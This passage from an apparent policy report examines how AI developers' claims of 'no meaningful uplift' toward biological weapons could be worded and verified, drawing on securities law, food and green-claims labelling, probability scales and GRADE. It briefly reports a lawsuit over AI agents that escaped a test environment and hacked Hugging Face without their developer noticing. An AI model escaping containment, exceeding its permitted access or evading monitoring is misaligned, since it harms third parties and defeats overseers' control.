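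In *Omnicare*, the Court did not require companies to disclose every fact that weighs against their opinion, because reasonable people know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence. One dissenting tester out of ten probably wouldn't make a reassurance misleading, but eight might. The case was about documents a company files when it sells shares to the public. Courts have applied its reasoning to some other statements to investors, but it gives no right to sue to members of the public who relied on a system card.

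Scientific claims get some further protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), another federal appeals court considered a journal article comparing drugs for premature babies with breathing problems. It refused to treat the article's conclusions as false advertising, because scientists legitimately disagreed about the subject and nobody had shown that the data were fraudulent. The court stressed that the article described its data and methods accurately. A developer could use this case to defend a debatable conclusion about uplift, but the defence would be far stronger if the developer had published the evidence for that conclusion.

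### A lawsuit about safety claims

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53, the state's first AI safety law. Pho (2026) had already pointed out in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack.

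California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a challenger doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. Under that approach, misleading 400 people would bring a defendant's penalty to $1 million, the maximum under SB 53. The state's claims were unproven when it filed them, and OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

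If the state wins, the decision could encourage challenges to other safety claims. But the state has the advantage of a known escape to compare with OpenAI's claims about secure testing. OpenAI learned about the escape only when Hugging Face told it. For "no meaningful uplift", the comparable event would be an attack, and even then investigators might not be able to tell how much the model had contributed, so a challenger would almost certainly have to work from test results.

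### Three versions of one reassurance

Suppose a developer could publish any of these statements about the same model:

1. "Our model gives no meaningful uplift towards biological weapons."
2. "Our model raises the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in laboratory task by less than 10 percentage points, compared with internet search without AI."
3. The second statement, followed by: "We tested this with 200 novices in October 2026. Six of the 100 with the model succeeded, and five of the 100 without it. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval was an increase of about 7 points."

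The numbers are invented. The main difference between the versions is what a challenger would need to prove.

| Version | What would make it false | What could prove that | Developer's likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | Uplift above whatever "meaningful" meant | Internal documents that set a margin, or uplift too large for any reasonable reader to dismiss | "We meant a larger amount" |
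| Defined | A true rise of 10 points or more | A larger trial of the same model on the same task | "Our belief was reasonable at the time" |
| Defined, with evidence | The same, or wrong figures for the trial | The same, or the trial's own records | The same for the conclusion, but little defence for figures it knew were wrong |

A court could find the first version false, but probably only in an extreme case or with revealing internal documents. If a challenger could prove a rise of 20 points, an email in which the developer's scientists called a rise of 10 "meaningful" would be very useful.

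The second version could be false without being illegal. If a later trial disproved it by showing a rise of 15 points, the good-faith exception in SB 53 should still protect a developer that had relied on a decent trial. A developer that had run no trial would probably lose that protection, and the FTC might object that the developer had no reasonable basis for the claim.

The third version is the easiest to check, because someone with access to the records can count the successes without running a new trial or arguing over what a word means. But the developer can also prove its good faith more easily, by pointing to a suitable test whose result supported what it wrote.

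Suppose the developer had also run a second trial, in which success rose from 5 percent to 25 percent, and didn't mention it. All three versions could then be misleading, even if nobody could establish the true uplift. The omission would be worst in the third version, because readers would assume that the trial they were shown was the only relevant one, or at least typical. With the first version, the developer might argue that it had weighed both trials in forming its opinion. That would be hard to argue under *Omnicare* if the second trial was the better one, but a challenger would first have to discover the second trial.

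### Whether liability rewards vagueness

A company's lawyer might recommend the first of those three versions, because exact statements give opponents something to disprove. Saying nothing is safer still. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the statute's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk. If companies did say less, the law would make their remaining statements more accurate but leave the public less informed.

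The objection is partly right. SB 53 penalises some false statements but doesn't require companies to make useful ones. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, but those summaries can describe the results mostly in adjectives. A company trying to minimise its legal risk would publish as few numbers as the statute allows.

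A vague statement still carries some legal risk. A developer that relies on SB 53's exception has to show that its statement was reasonable, which is easier if it fixed a margin in advance and ran a suitable trial. A developer that never decided what "meaningful" meant would have to explain how it knew the uplift wasn't meaningful. In *Omnicare*, the Court considered a similar worry, that companies would stop sharing their opinions with investors. It answered that a company could avoid misleading investors by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it was.

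That answer works better for findings than for promises. The good-faith exception protects a developer if an honest measurement it reports proves wrong. But SB 53 has no equivalent exception for a developer that promises in its framework to add safeguards whenever a trial shows a rise of 10 points, then fails to add them at 11. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why a company might prefer an ambiguous promise. Legislators could weaken that incentive by requiring measurable thresholds, as the European Code does, and allowing a defence only for developers that set one and misapplied it in good faith.

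## What prescribed wording has done in other fields

Food regulators have defined "low fat" with a numerical limit. Consumer regulators have banned words such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller explains them. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists use lists of phrases with set meanings. Researchers have tested several of these approaches on readers, and many readers still misunderstood the wording.

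### Giving "low fat" a number

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Food Labeling* (1993) defined "free", "low", "light", "reduced" and several other words used on food labels. An American food can be labelled "low fat" only if a standard serving contains 3 grams of fat or less. The European Union also set the limit at 3 grams, but per 100 grams of solid food, according to the British Department of Health's *Nutrition and health claims made on foods*.

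The two rules give different results more often than a reader would expect from their shared number. A biscuit that is 5 percent fat counts as low fat in the United States, where regulators judge foods with small servings by a 50-gram portion, but not in Europe. A yogurt that is 2.5 percent fat qualifies in Europe but not in the United States, because a standard 170-gram serving contains 4.25 grams of fat. A numerical limit on uplift could also give conflicting results unless the task and the baseline were fixed.

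US and EU lawmakers both expected companies to switch to synonyms. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the rule on "fat free" also covers "no fat", "zero fat" and "negligible source of fat". A food can carry any of these claims only if it has less than half a gram of fat per serving. The EU rule on "low fat" covers any claim consumers are likely to understand in the same way. The EU also bans "95% fat free", which is true of a food with 5 percent fat but makes it sound leaner than it is. A law that defined only "meaningful uplift" would leave developers free to write "material uplift" or "substantial uplift".

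Inspectors can check a fat claim without the company's help by buying the food and measuring it. The FDA combines one package from each of 12 randomly chosen cases and treats a label as wrong if the fat exceeds the declared figure by more than 20 percent. Jumpertz and colleagues (2013) measured 24 American snack foods and found that calories were typically about 4 percent above the label, with no significant difference for fat. The sample was small, but anyone with a laboratory could repeat the work.

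The best evidence that companies change their products to suit a limit comes from Chile. Since 2016, packaged foods there have had to carry a black warning label if they exceed set limits for sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51 to 44 percent in the first year or so. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) found breakfast cereals bunched just under the limits. The government wanted companies to reformulate, so the rule partly succeeded, but a cereal slightly under the limit is hardly healthier than one slightly over it. Chile's warning is compulsory, and a voluntary claim such as "low fat" may give companies less reason to change a recipe.

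A limit can also hide amounts that fall below it. American companies list trans fat as zero when a serving has less than half a gram. Clapp and colleagues (2014) found that 391 of 4,340 top-selling packaged foods contained partially hydrogenated oil, the main artificial source of trans fat. Of those, 84 percent listed zero grams of trans fat. Someone who ate several servings a day could take in a good deal of trans fat from foods whose labels listed none. Uplift from a series of AI models could add up in the same way, even if each model gave an amount just below a margin.

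Buyers also read more into a nutrition claim than its definition covers. Roe, Levy and Derby (1999), using data from an FDA experiment, found that shoppers who saw a health or nutrient claim on the front of a package were less likely to check the nutrition panel. They also tended to credit the product with benefits the claim did not mention. Taillie and colleagues (2017) examined the purchases of more than 40,000 American households and found "low" or "no" claims on 13 percent of the food and 35 percent of the drinks. Products with these claims had a better nutritional profile on average, but not in every food group, so the claim was an unreliable guide to the whole product.

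The best-known experiment on this subject is also the least dependable. Wansink and Chandon (2006) offered sweets to visitors at a university open day. Visitors ate an average of 244 calories of sweets labelled "low-fat", against 190 calories of sweets labelled as regular. Cornell University later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research, including misreporting data, so these figures need independent support before anyone relies on them.

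The FDA anticipated that a claim about one nutrient could distract from another. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a food that carries a nutrient claim needs a notice if a serving has more than 13 grams of fat, 4 grams of saturated fat, 60 milligrams of cholesterol or 480 milligrams of sodium. A company can sell a salty soup as low fat, but it has to direct the buyer to the sodium figure. A similar rule for AI would let a developer report little uplift for novices as long as it also directed readers to any worse result for trained biologists.

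### Banning the word unless the seller explains it

The FTC's Green Guides, first issued in 1992 and revised in 2012, advise companies not to use "green" or "eco-friendly" without qualification, rather than setting a level of greenness that would justify the words. The Guides' reason is that buyers find so many meanings in the words that hardly any product could live up to them all.

The FTC based this partly on an online study of 3,777 people. When participants saw a product described only as "green", 61 percent believed it was made from recycled materials and 59 percent believed it was recyclable. About 27 percent thought an unqualified "green" or "eco-friendly" claim meant the product had no negative effect on the environment. People read specific promises into the vague word, and readers of "no meaningful uplift" may well do the same.

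The Guides are advice, so the FTC still has to prove deception under its general powers. In 2022 it obtained penalties of $2.5 million from Kohl's and $3 million from Walmart, American retailers that had sold rayon as bamboo and advertised its environmental benefits. The penalties were large for such cases, but the main allegation concerned the fibre, which a laboratory can identify, so the FTC did not have to establish what counts as "eco-friendly".

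The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) goes further by blacklisting generic environmental claims. National authorities have had to apply it since 27 September 2026, and they don't need to show that a blacklisted claim affected anyone's purchase. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a written or spoken claim is generic if the seller does not specify it "in clear and prominent terms on the same medium". "Climate-friendly packaging" is therefore illegal on its own, but a company can write that all the energy used to make the packaging comes from renewable sources. Claims on a sustainability label fall under separate rules.

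A company can still use a generic word if it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance", for example through the EU's official ecolabel or a class A energy rating. The performance has to match the claim. A class A energy rating can support "energy efficient", but the ecolabel can't support "biodegradable" if its criteria for that product don't include biodegradability. Environmental performance alone can't support "sustainable" or "responsible", because these words also refer to how a company treats people.

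A specific claim can mislead too. A buyer can't tell from the energy used to make a package whether it will end up in the sea. Other parts of the Directive address some of these cases by banning claims about a whole product that are true of only one part. They also require companies that compare products to explain their method, name the products and suppliers, and say how they keep the information up to date. Several of AI developers' comparative statements would fail that last requirement.

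The evidence that prompted the EU's rules is weaker than its publicity suggests. A 2020 study examined 150 claims and found that 53.3 percent were vague, misleading or unfounded and 40 percent were unsubstantiated, according to *Consumer protection*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Even if the claims were a random sample, the first figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The European Commission's *Green claims* omits that the figure covers only the claims examined and states that "53% of green claims" have these faults.

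A second exercise had a larger problem of the same kind. The European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021) reported that national authorities suspected 42 percent of the claims they screened were exaggerated, false or deceptive. But Abnett's *'Greenwashing' is rampant in online stores, consumer authorities find* (2021) reported that the authorities had started with 344 "seemingly dubious" claims. The 42 percent is a share of claims that already looked suspicious, so it would be wrong to quote it as a share of all green claims.

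According to the Norwegian consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, sellers in the same screening used vague words such as "conscious" or "eco-friendly" in 37 percent of cases and gave no easily accessible evidence in 59 percent. Missing evidence was therefore more common than vague wording among these claims, and a ban on vague words would not by itself make sellers provide evidence.

By the middle of November 2026 the ban had applied for less than seven weeks, too short a time to judge it by enforcement. The Legal 500's *The Green Claims Directive Is Dead* (2026), an article for advertisers, describes one early response, in which the airline Lufthansa renamed its "Green Fare" the "Impact Fare" and said the change reflected new regulatory requirements. The new name is less likely to overstate the fare's benefits, but passengers can learn even less from it about what the extra money buys.

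Authorities had already had some success under older, more general rules. In 2022 the Dutch consumer regulator objected to the clothing company H&M's use of "Conscious" and the sports retailer Decathlon's use of "Ecodesign". Both companies promised to change or drop the terms, and H&M gave €500,000 to sustainable causes and Decathlon €400,000. This suggests that a regulator can sometimes get rid of an undefined word without a special ban, though it has to argue each case.

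The *Legal 500* article warns that silence could become the safest course for advertisers. This happened at least once, in 2024, when Canada tightened its law to require companies to substantiate environmental claims and the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, removed nearly everything from its website. A critic could say the law worked, if the claims were unsupported, but readers also lost whatever accurate information the site had contained.

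### The missing rule about evidence

The Commission had planned a companion law, the Green Claims Directive, to set out what proof companies would need. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the March 2023 proposal would have required recognised scientific evidence and an assessment of significant effects over a product's life cycle. An accredited independent body would have checked each claim before the company used it. Parliament backed the proposal in 2024 by 467 votes to 65, with 74 abstentions. National governments wanted to exempt some simpler claims from the full procedure.

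In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and a final round of talks was cancelled. The EESC's *Withdrawal of the Green Claims Directive*, from an EU advisory committee, lists complaints that the requirements were too burdensome and the scope too broad, as well as disputes over how to calculate environmental footprints. Euronews (2025) questioned whether the Commission had the power to withdraw the proposal, because a 2015 court ruling allowed withdrawal only in justified cases, such as deadlock or an obsolete proposal.

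The proposal then stalled for more than a year. On 4 November 2026 the Commission listed it for withdrawal within six months, saying it was unlikely to win enough support from national governments. Loyens & Loeff's *Green Claims Directive Set To Be Withdrawn, But Anti-greenwashing Rules Remain* (2026) notes that the proposal remains formally pending until the Commission completes the procedure, and that companies have no detailed, common method for substantiating their claims.

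So the EU banned the words but did not agree on what proof to require. Lawmakers could easily repeat this with AI. Researchers disagree about how to measure uplift at least as much as about how to measure environmental footprints, and a ban on "no meaningful uplift" would be much simpler to write than a rule on what trial a developer must run. A developer could then comply with the ban by making a precise claim about an easy test.

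### Fixed scales of likelihood

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates, described the problem of loose wording. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which were much higher than the official had assumed.

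Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the estimate with him what odds they had meant by the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. They had written the sentence and agreed on its wording without agreeing on what it claimed. This was one informal survey of a small group, but it shows that experts can be as divided over a phrase as the public.

American intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has its own scale, which assigns different ranges to the same words.

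| Phrase | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| About even | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 60 percent chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". An official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale each one uses.

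Most readers don't apply the scale even when they have it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant by phrases such as "very likely". Some participants had no guidance, some could consult the IPCC's table, and others saw the numerical range inside the sentence. People read "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" as more likely. The table helped very little. Putting the range in the sentence brought answers closer to the intended meaning, though not all the way.

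Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the study with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern, so the result is unlikely to be specific to English or to American volunteers. However, the participants were members of the public, and they were guessing what authors meant rather than making decisions.

Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with ICD 203 and 924 participants. When people saw only the phrases, an average of 32 percent of their answers matched the official meaning. When the numerical range appeared in brackets beside the phrase, 66 percent did. Linking to the full table, or showing a box when the reader moved the mouse over the phrase, did not substantially improve the results. A definition in a footnote or a separate policy document, where AI developers usually put theirs, would probably do no better.

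Negative wording makes the problem worse. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the 2009 data and found that people disagreed more over "very unlikely" than over "very likely", and shifted its meaning further towards 50%. Reassurances are nearly always worded negatively, so a developer that writes "very unlikely to help" may leave some readers more worried than it intended, while others take the phrase as a flat denial.

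Words also lead people to overestimate small risks. European regulators use "common" for a side effect affecting 1 to 10 percent of patients, and "rare" for one affecting 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) described two side effects to 120 patients taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put their chance of getting it at 34 percent on average, while those who read the actual figure of 2.5 percent put it at 8 percent. For pancreatitis, a "rare" effect with a true rate of 0.04 percent, the averages were 18 percent and 2 percent. Patients given the figures still overestimated both risks, but by much less.

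### Medicine's sentences about size and certainty

GRADE, a system that many medical reviewers use to rate evidence, has standard sentences that combine the size of an effect with the quality of the evidence, neither of which a probability scale shows. Reviewers first decide how large the effect is, which requires choosing the smallest effect that matters. They then rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for faults such as too few participants, inconsistent results or patients unlike the ones the reader cares about.

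| Certainty | If the effect is large | If there is little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | The drug results in a large reduction | The drug results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | The drug likely results in a large reduction | The drug likely results in little to no difference |
| Low | The drug may result in a large reduction | The drug may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

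The bottom row is the most useful one for anyone writing about uplift. If the evidence is bad enough, the prescribed sentence is the same whatever the trial found, so an author can't report a tiny, inconclusive study as showing "little to no difference". The prescribed wording also distinguishes a well-supported finding of no effect from a failure to find an effect, whereas "no significant difference" can mean either.

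There is less evidence that these sentences work than their wide use suggests. Santesso and colleagues (2020) developed the current list through workshops with 80 people and a survey of 110 who write or use medical reviews, and they revised any wording that 40 percent or more found unacceptable. This process did not test whether readers understood the sentences. In an earlier randomised trial with 193 members of the public, Santesso and colleagues (2015) found that 53 percent understood the benefits, harms and quality of the evidence with a new style of summary, compared with 18 percent with the old one. The new summary used standard statements about certainty, but it also presented numbers differently, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the sentences.

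The word "may" is easy to misread. In ordinary English, "may result in little to no difference" sounds as if the drug might do nothing or might do a lot. A reader has to know the system to recognise it as a low-certainty finding of no important effect. Reviewers often reduce this problem by putting the certainty rating and the numbers beside the sentence.

### Health claims that shoppers could not rank

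The FDA tried to convey the strength of evidence to people with no training. It had preferred to allow only well-supported health claims on food and supplements, but in *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) a federal appeals court ruled that it could not reject weaker claims without considering whether a disclaimer would stop them from misleading people. In 2003 the FDA set out four levels of evidence, from A to D, with standard wording for the lower three. In one claim at the lowest level, shoppers read that "very limited and preliminary" research suggests tomatoes may reduce the risk of prostate cancer, and that the FDA sees little evidence for it.

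Derby and Levy (2005) tested such disclaimers for the FDA on shoppers in American malls. Wording alone did not reliably convey which claims had stronger support. Letter grades conveyed the order better, but shoppers could be more confident in a claim with a B than in the same claim with no grade, even though the FDA reserved ungraded claims for the best evidence.

Kapsak and colleagues (2008) found similar results in a larger online survey of 5,642 adults for the International Food Information Council, which the food industry supports. People struggled to tell the four levels apart, especially from words alone. A graphic like a school report card helped them distinguish the levels, but it also changed what they thought of the product's quality and safety, because they took the grade as a rating of the food. The FDA wanted it to rate the scientific evidence.

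That confusion would be dangerous in a statement about AI. If a developer wrote "low certainty of uplift", some readers would take it to mean low uplift. If a verifier gave the evidence a B, a press officer could say the model got a B for safety.

### Which parts would work for uplift

The EU's rule about the "same medium" seems the easiest to borrow, because an outsider could enforce it without seeing any withheld evidence. An outsider can tell from a developer's statement whether it names the actor, the baseline and the margin, just as an inspector can read a packet. The experiment by Wintle and colleagues also supports putting this information in the statement itself, since readers made little use of definitions they had to look up.

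A similar rule for reassurances about AI and biological weapons would need a wider scope than the EU Directive, which covers marketing to consumers. The Directive normally excludes companies' reports to investors and claims made to other businesses. Officials, journalists and institutional customers are the people most likely to act on these reassurances, so a rule with the same scope would miss most of the statements that matter. The Directive's exemption for "recognised excellent" performance would have no counterpart, because no public body runs a scheme for uplift comparable to an ecolabel.

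In the United States, an outright ban on the phrase "no meaningful uplift" would also be vulnerable in court. *Pearson* rested on the constitutional protection of commercial speech, and a developer could argue that requiring an explanation would prevent deception just as well as a ban. A rule that allowed the phrase as long as the explanation appeared next to it would be easier to defend and almost as effective.

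A numerical definition transfers less well to AI. Anybody can measure fat, but even the expensive laboratory trial with 153 novices could not rule out a doubling of their success rate. Developers also usually run the tests themselves, so their results can bunch under a limit because they adjusted the test instead of the model, or stopped trying to raise the model's score while it was still below the limit. Bunching would be welcome when it comes from changing the model, as Amazon did after the radiological result, just as a regulator would want a food company to change its product.

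Publishing the measured figure along with the limit would solve part of this problem, because readers could see how close the model came to it. When a rule lets companies replace a small number with a zero, as with trans fat labels, readers can't see the actual amount.

GRADE is the best suited of these schemes to a shortage of trials, because it prescribes wording for weak evidence. The 153-person trial was randomised, but it had few successes and used models from mid-2025. If the smallest increase in the success rate that mattered were ten percentage points, a reviewer might rate the certainty as low and write that those models "may result in little to no difference" to whether novices complete the tasks. If the smallest increase that mattered were a doubling of the success rate, the interval would be too wide to support even that wording.

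But GRADE also depends on open evidence. When reviewers call the evidence for a drug "moderate", anyone who disagrees can read the same trials and publish a different rating. If a developer rates its own withheld evidence as "high certainty", outsiders can't check the rating. A verifier with access to the evidence could instead assign the rating and list the reasons for any deduction, such as a small sample or an older model, with little risk of helping an attacker.

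A more basic problem with the likelihood scales is that nobody can check whether their users are right about biological attacks. Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what later happened and found that the analysts were well calibrated, if slightly too cautious. Biological attacks have been far too rare for a similar check, and will hopefully remain so. Developers could build a record on a related question by predicting the results of their own trials, as outside forecasters did for the novice trial, where they overestimated both groups. Publishing these predictions over time would give readers some idea of how much to trust a developer's judgement.

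The scales are also too coarse at low probabilities. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1 percent. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, a 1 percent chance means 100 expected deaths and a 0.01 percent chance means one expected death, yet both would get the same phrase. A statement about the risk of an attack needs at least an order of magnitude, such as "between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand", or an admission that the author can't give one.

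The same statement may work for both specialists and the public. In the experiments, a number beside the phrase helped ordinary readers, and a specialist would want the number anyway. The FDA's experience suggests that giving the public a letter grade or a traffic light would be a mistake, because people would think it rated the model rather than the evidence.

Experts may need as much help writing reassurances as reading them. When Anthropic or a verifier asks a panel of specialists whether a model's help is significant, the panel can agree on "not significant" while its members have very different amounts in mind, as Kent's colleagues did. The organiser can easily check for this by asking each specialist, before any discussion, to write down how large an increase they think the model gives and how large an increase would worry them. If the answers range from 5 points to 50, the panel has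 not reached a joint conclusion, and the developer should publish the range instead of "not significant".

Rules about wording also can't stop a company from saying nothing. American food labelling offers some evidence of this, because the government eventually required a nutrition panel on nearly all packaged food, whether or not the company made a claim. Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets and found that, before the panel became compulsory, low-fat dressings carried nutrition information while most of the fattier ones did not. After it became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Leaving the information off had protected their sales, even though shoppers could have guessed why it was missing. A rule on how to phrase a reassurance would similarly have the most effect on developers that already publish their results, unless lawmakers also required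 the others to report the same few figures.

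## Drafting a statement that can be checked later

A developer doesn't have to wait for a law on wording to write a reassurance that outsiders can check, but it has to start drafting before it tests the model. Most ways of explaining away an old statement rely on somebody deciding afterwards what a word meant.

### Write the definition first

The author begins with a page that defines the imagined attacker, the tools that person has without the model, the task that stands in for the dangerous one, what the testers will measure, and how large a rise will count as meaningful. The author then dates the page and gives a copy to someone outside the company. This is worth doing even for a study without statistics. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who think formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift, still want researchers to derive their notion of uplift from an explicit model of the risk.

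The page should also contain the possible conclusions, with blanks for the numbers. There are usually three: the rise is smaller than the margin, it is larger, or the results are too uncertain to show which. Writing them in advance makes it harder to invent another after a disappointing result.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, asks developers to publish which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before testing. Some tests can support only one of these conclusions. In one of the standard's invented examples, science undergraduates score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower is very unlikely to be an expert at laboratory troubleshooting, but one that scores higher might only be good at multiple-choice questions, so the developer has to test it further.

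### Choose the sentence that the evidence permits

When the results arrive, the author needs a sentence that covers both the size of the uplift and the quality of the evidence. The table below illustrates this with an idea borrowed from GRADE, medicine's system of standard sentences. Nobody has tested the table on readers. D is the margin, and each phrase would need to appear with its figures.

| Certainty | Typical evidence | If the rise looks smaller than D | If the rise looks larger than D |
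|---|---|---|---|
| High | A sound trial of this model, with the whole confidence interval on one side of D | "Any rise in success on this task is smaller than D." | "The model raises success on this task by more than D." |
| Moderate | The same, but with one serious weakness, such as an older model | "Any rise is probably smaller than D." | "The model probably raises success by more than D." |
| Low | Specialists' judgement, or a trial with several weaknesses | "Weak evidence suggests that any rise is smaller than D." | "Weak evidence suggests a rise of more than D." |
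| Very low | No relevant test, or an interval with D well inside it | "We cannot tell whether the rise is smaller than D." | "We cannot tell whether the rise is smaller than D." |

The third row avoids GRADE's "may", which is easy to misread. If the evidence is withheld, a verifier should choose the row.

"We cannot tell" is probably the right conclusion more often than developers use it. It applies when a trial is too small to rule out uplift as large as the margin, when nobody has tested the kind of actor in question (such as trained biologists, if all the participants were novices), and when every recent model scores near the top of the test.

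Sometimes a statement is hard to check because its terms are poorly defined. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company considered the threshold too loosely defined to judge. Another trial would not have settled the question, because nobody had decided how much help from the model would count as passing.

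A developer that writes "we cannot tell" should therefore also state the obstacle, what would remove it, and which protections apply in the meantime. Without these details, the phrase is no better than "cannot rule out".

### Publish most of the parts and seal the rest

A full claim has nine parts, and five of them are almost always safe to publish: the actor, the baseline, the margin, the confidence and the date. The model version and the outcome measure are normally safe too. An attacker learns nothing useful from the fact that the participants were second-year students, or that a rise of ten points would have worried the developer. The author needs to keep the actor general, though. "A biology graduate with $15,000" is harmless, but naming a piece of equipment that the person owns could point to a particular route.

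The task is riskier to describe, because an exact description may reveal which part of the work matters most. The points where people failed are even more sensitive, because a list of them would show an attacker what to practise and, if it marked the ones the model fixed, what to ask the model.

The method can also be hazardous if it includes ways around the model's safeguards. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post in a series by an international network of AI institutes, compares publishing such techniques to handing out a playbook. It recommends preparing different versions for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer that has to fix the problem. When evaluators withhold test questions, it suggests they publish how they built and checked the set, possibly with made-up examples.

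A sealed definition could cover the parts that have to stay private. Before testing, the developer would write down the exact task, the marking rules and the failures it expects, and give the document to a verifier. It could be kept in the secure register that Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI institutes to run. The verifier would check that the document was specific enough to be proved wrong, then publish the date and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one character.

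After the test, the verifier would compare the sealed document with what the testers did. It would publish a few sentences confirming that the task and the margin had not changed and that the published figures match the records. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already accepts an outside body's attestation in place of details that are too dangerous to publish. Recalculating the figures is worthwhile. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found significant coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code.

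If a regulator later had to decide what a developer had meant by "significantly help", it could open the document. A developer could still lodge five definitions and mention only the one that its model passed. The verifier can close this loophole by publishing how many definitions each developer has lodged and how many of those the developer has reported on.

### State what would change the verdict

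A reader can't tell whether a developer was prepared to reach the opposite conclusion unless the developer describes a result that would have led to it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looked for such a description in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found none that was concrete enough. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine the results.

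Developers may object that they weigh the evidence as a whole and can't reduce it to a rule. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative list of worrying results, registered in advance, which developers may revise if they get new information.

Even an indicative list can miss an alarming result if it requires several conditions to be met. In a sample passage in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, an invented developer would raise a model's risk level if it met at least three of five conditions. These included a rise of 30 percentage points in a novice trial and beating the average human expert on two or more tests. A model could raise novices' success by 80 percentage points, beat the average expert on every test, and still stay at the lower level because it met only those two conditions. Letting one sufficiently alarming result raise the risk level by itself would be safer.

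### When the definition changes, judge earlier models twice

A developer that changes a definition should republish its earlier verdicts under both the old and new wordings, and do the same for its next few models. Statistical offices often publish old and new series side by side when they change how they measure unemployment or prices. The work is mostly writing, since the developer already has the evidence.

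Anthropic could have done this for Mythos 5 after it revised CB-2. If the verdict under the old wording had been awkward, the company could also have explained why it thought that wording was a poor guide.

### Two reassurances rewritten

The first vague statement is "AI models provide no significant uplift", the usual summary of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A developer that wanted to cite the trial could write this:

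> In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete three low-risk tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models and the internet completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers. At 95 percent confidence, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The data exclude a rise of more than about 7 percentage points. We did not define how large an uplift would be meaningful before seeing these results, so we do not say whether any uplift was meaningful. We cannot tell whether AI doubles a novice's chances. If AI makes no difference, a trial with about 460 people in each group could probably exclude a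 doubling. This trial did not include trained biologists or models released since that summer.

If the full statement is too long for a newspaper, a press officer can give this one-sentence version without misleading readers: "In a 2025 trial, about as many novices succeeded without AI as with it, but the trial was too small to rule out AI doubling their chances."

The second vague statement is "Extensive internal testing, which we cannot share for security reasons, shows that our model gives no meaningful uplift to threat actors." Everything in the rewritten version is invented, including the developer, the institute and the results:

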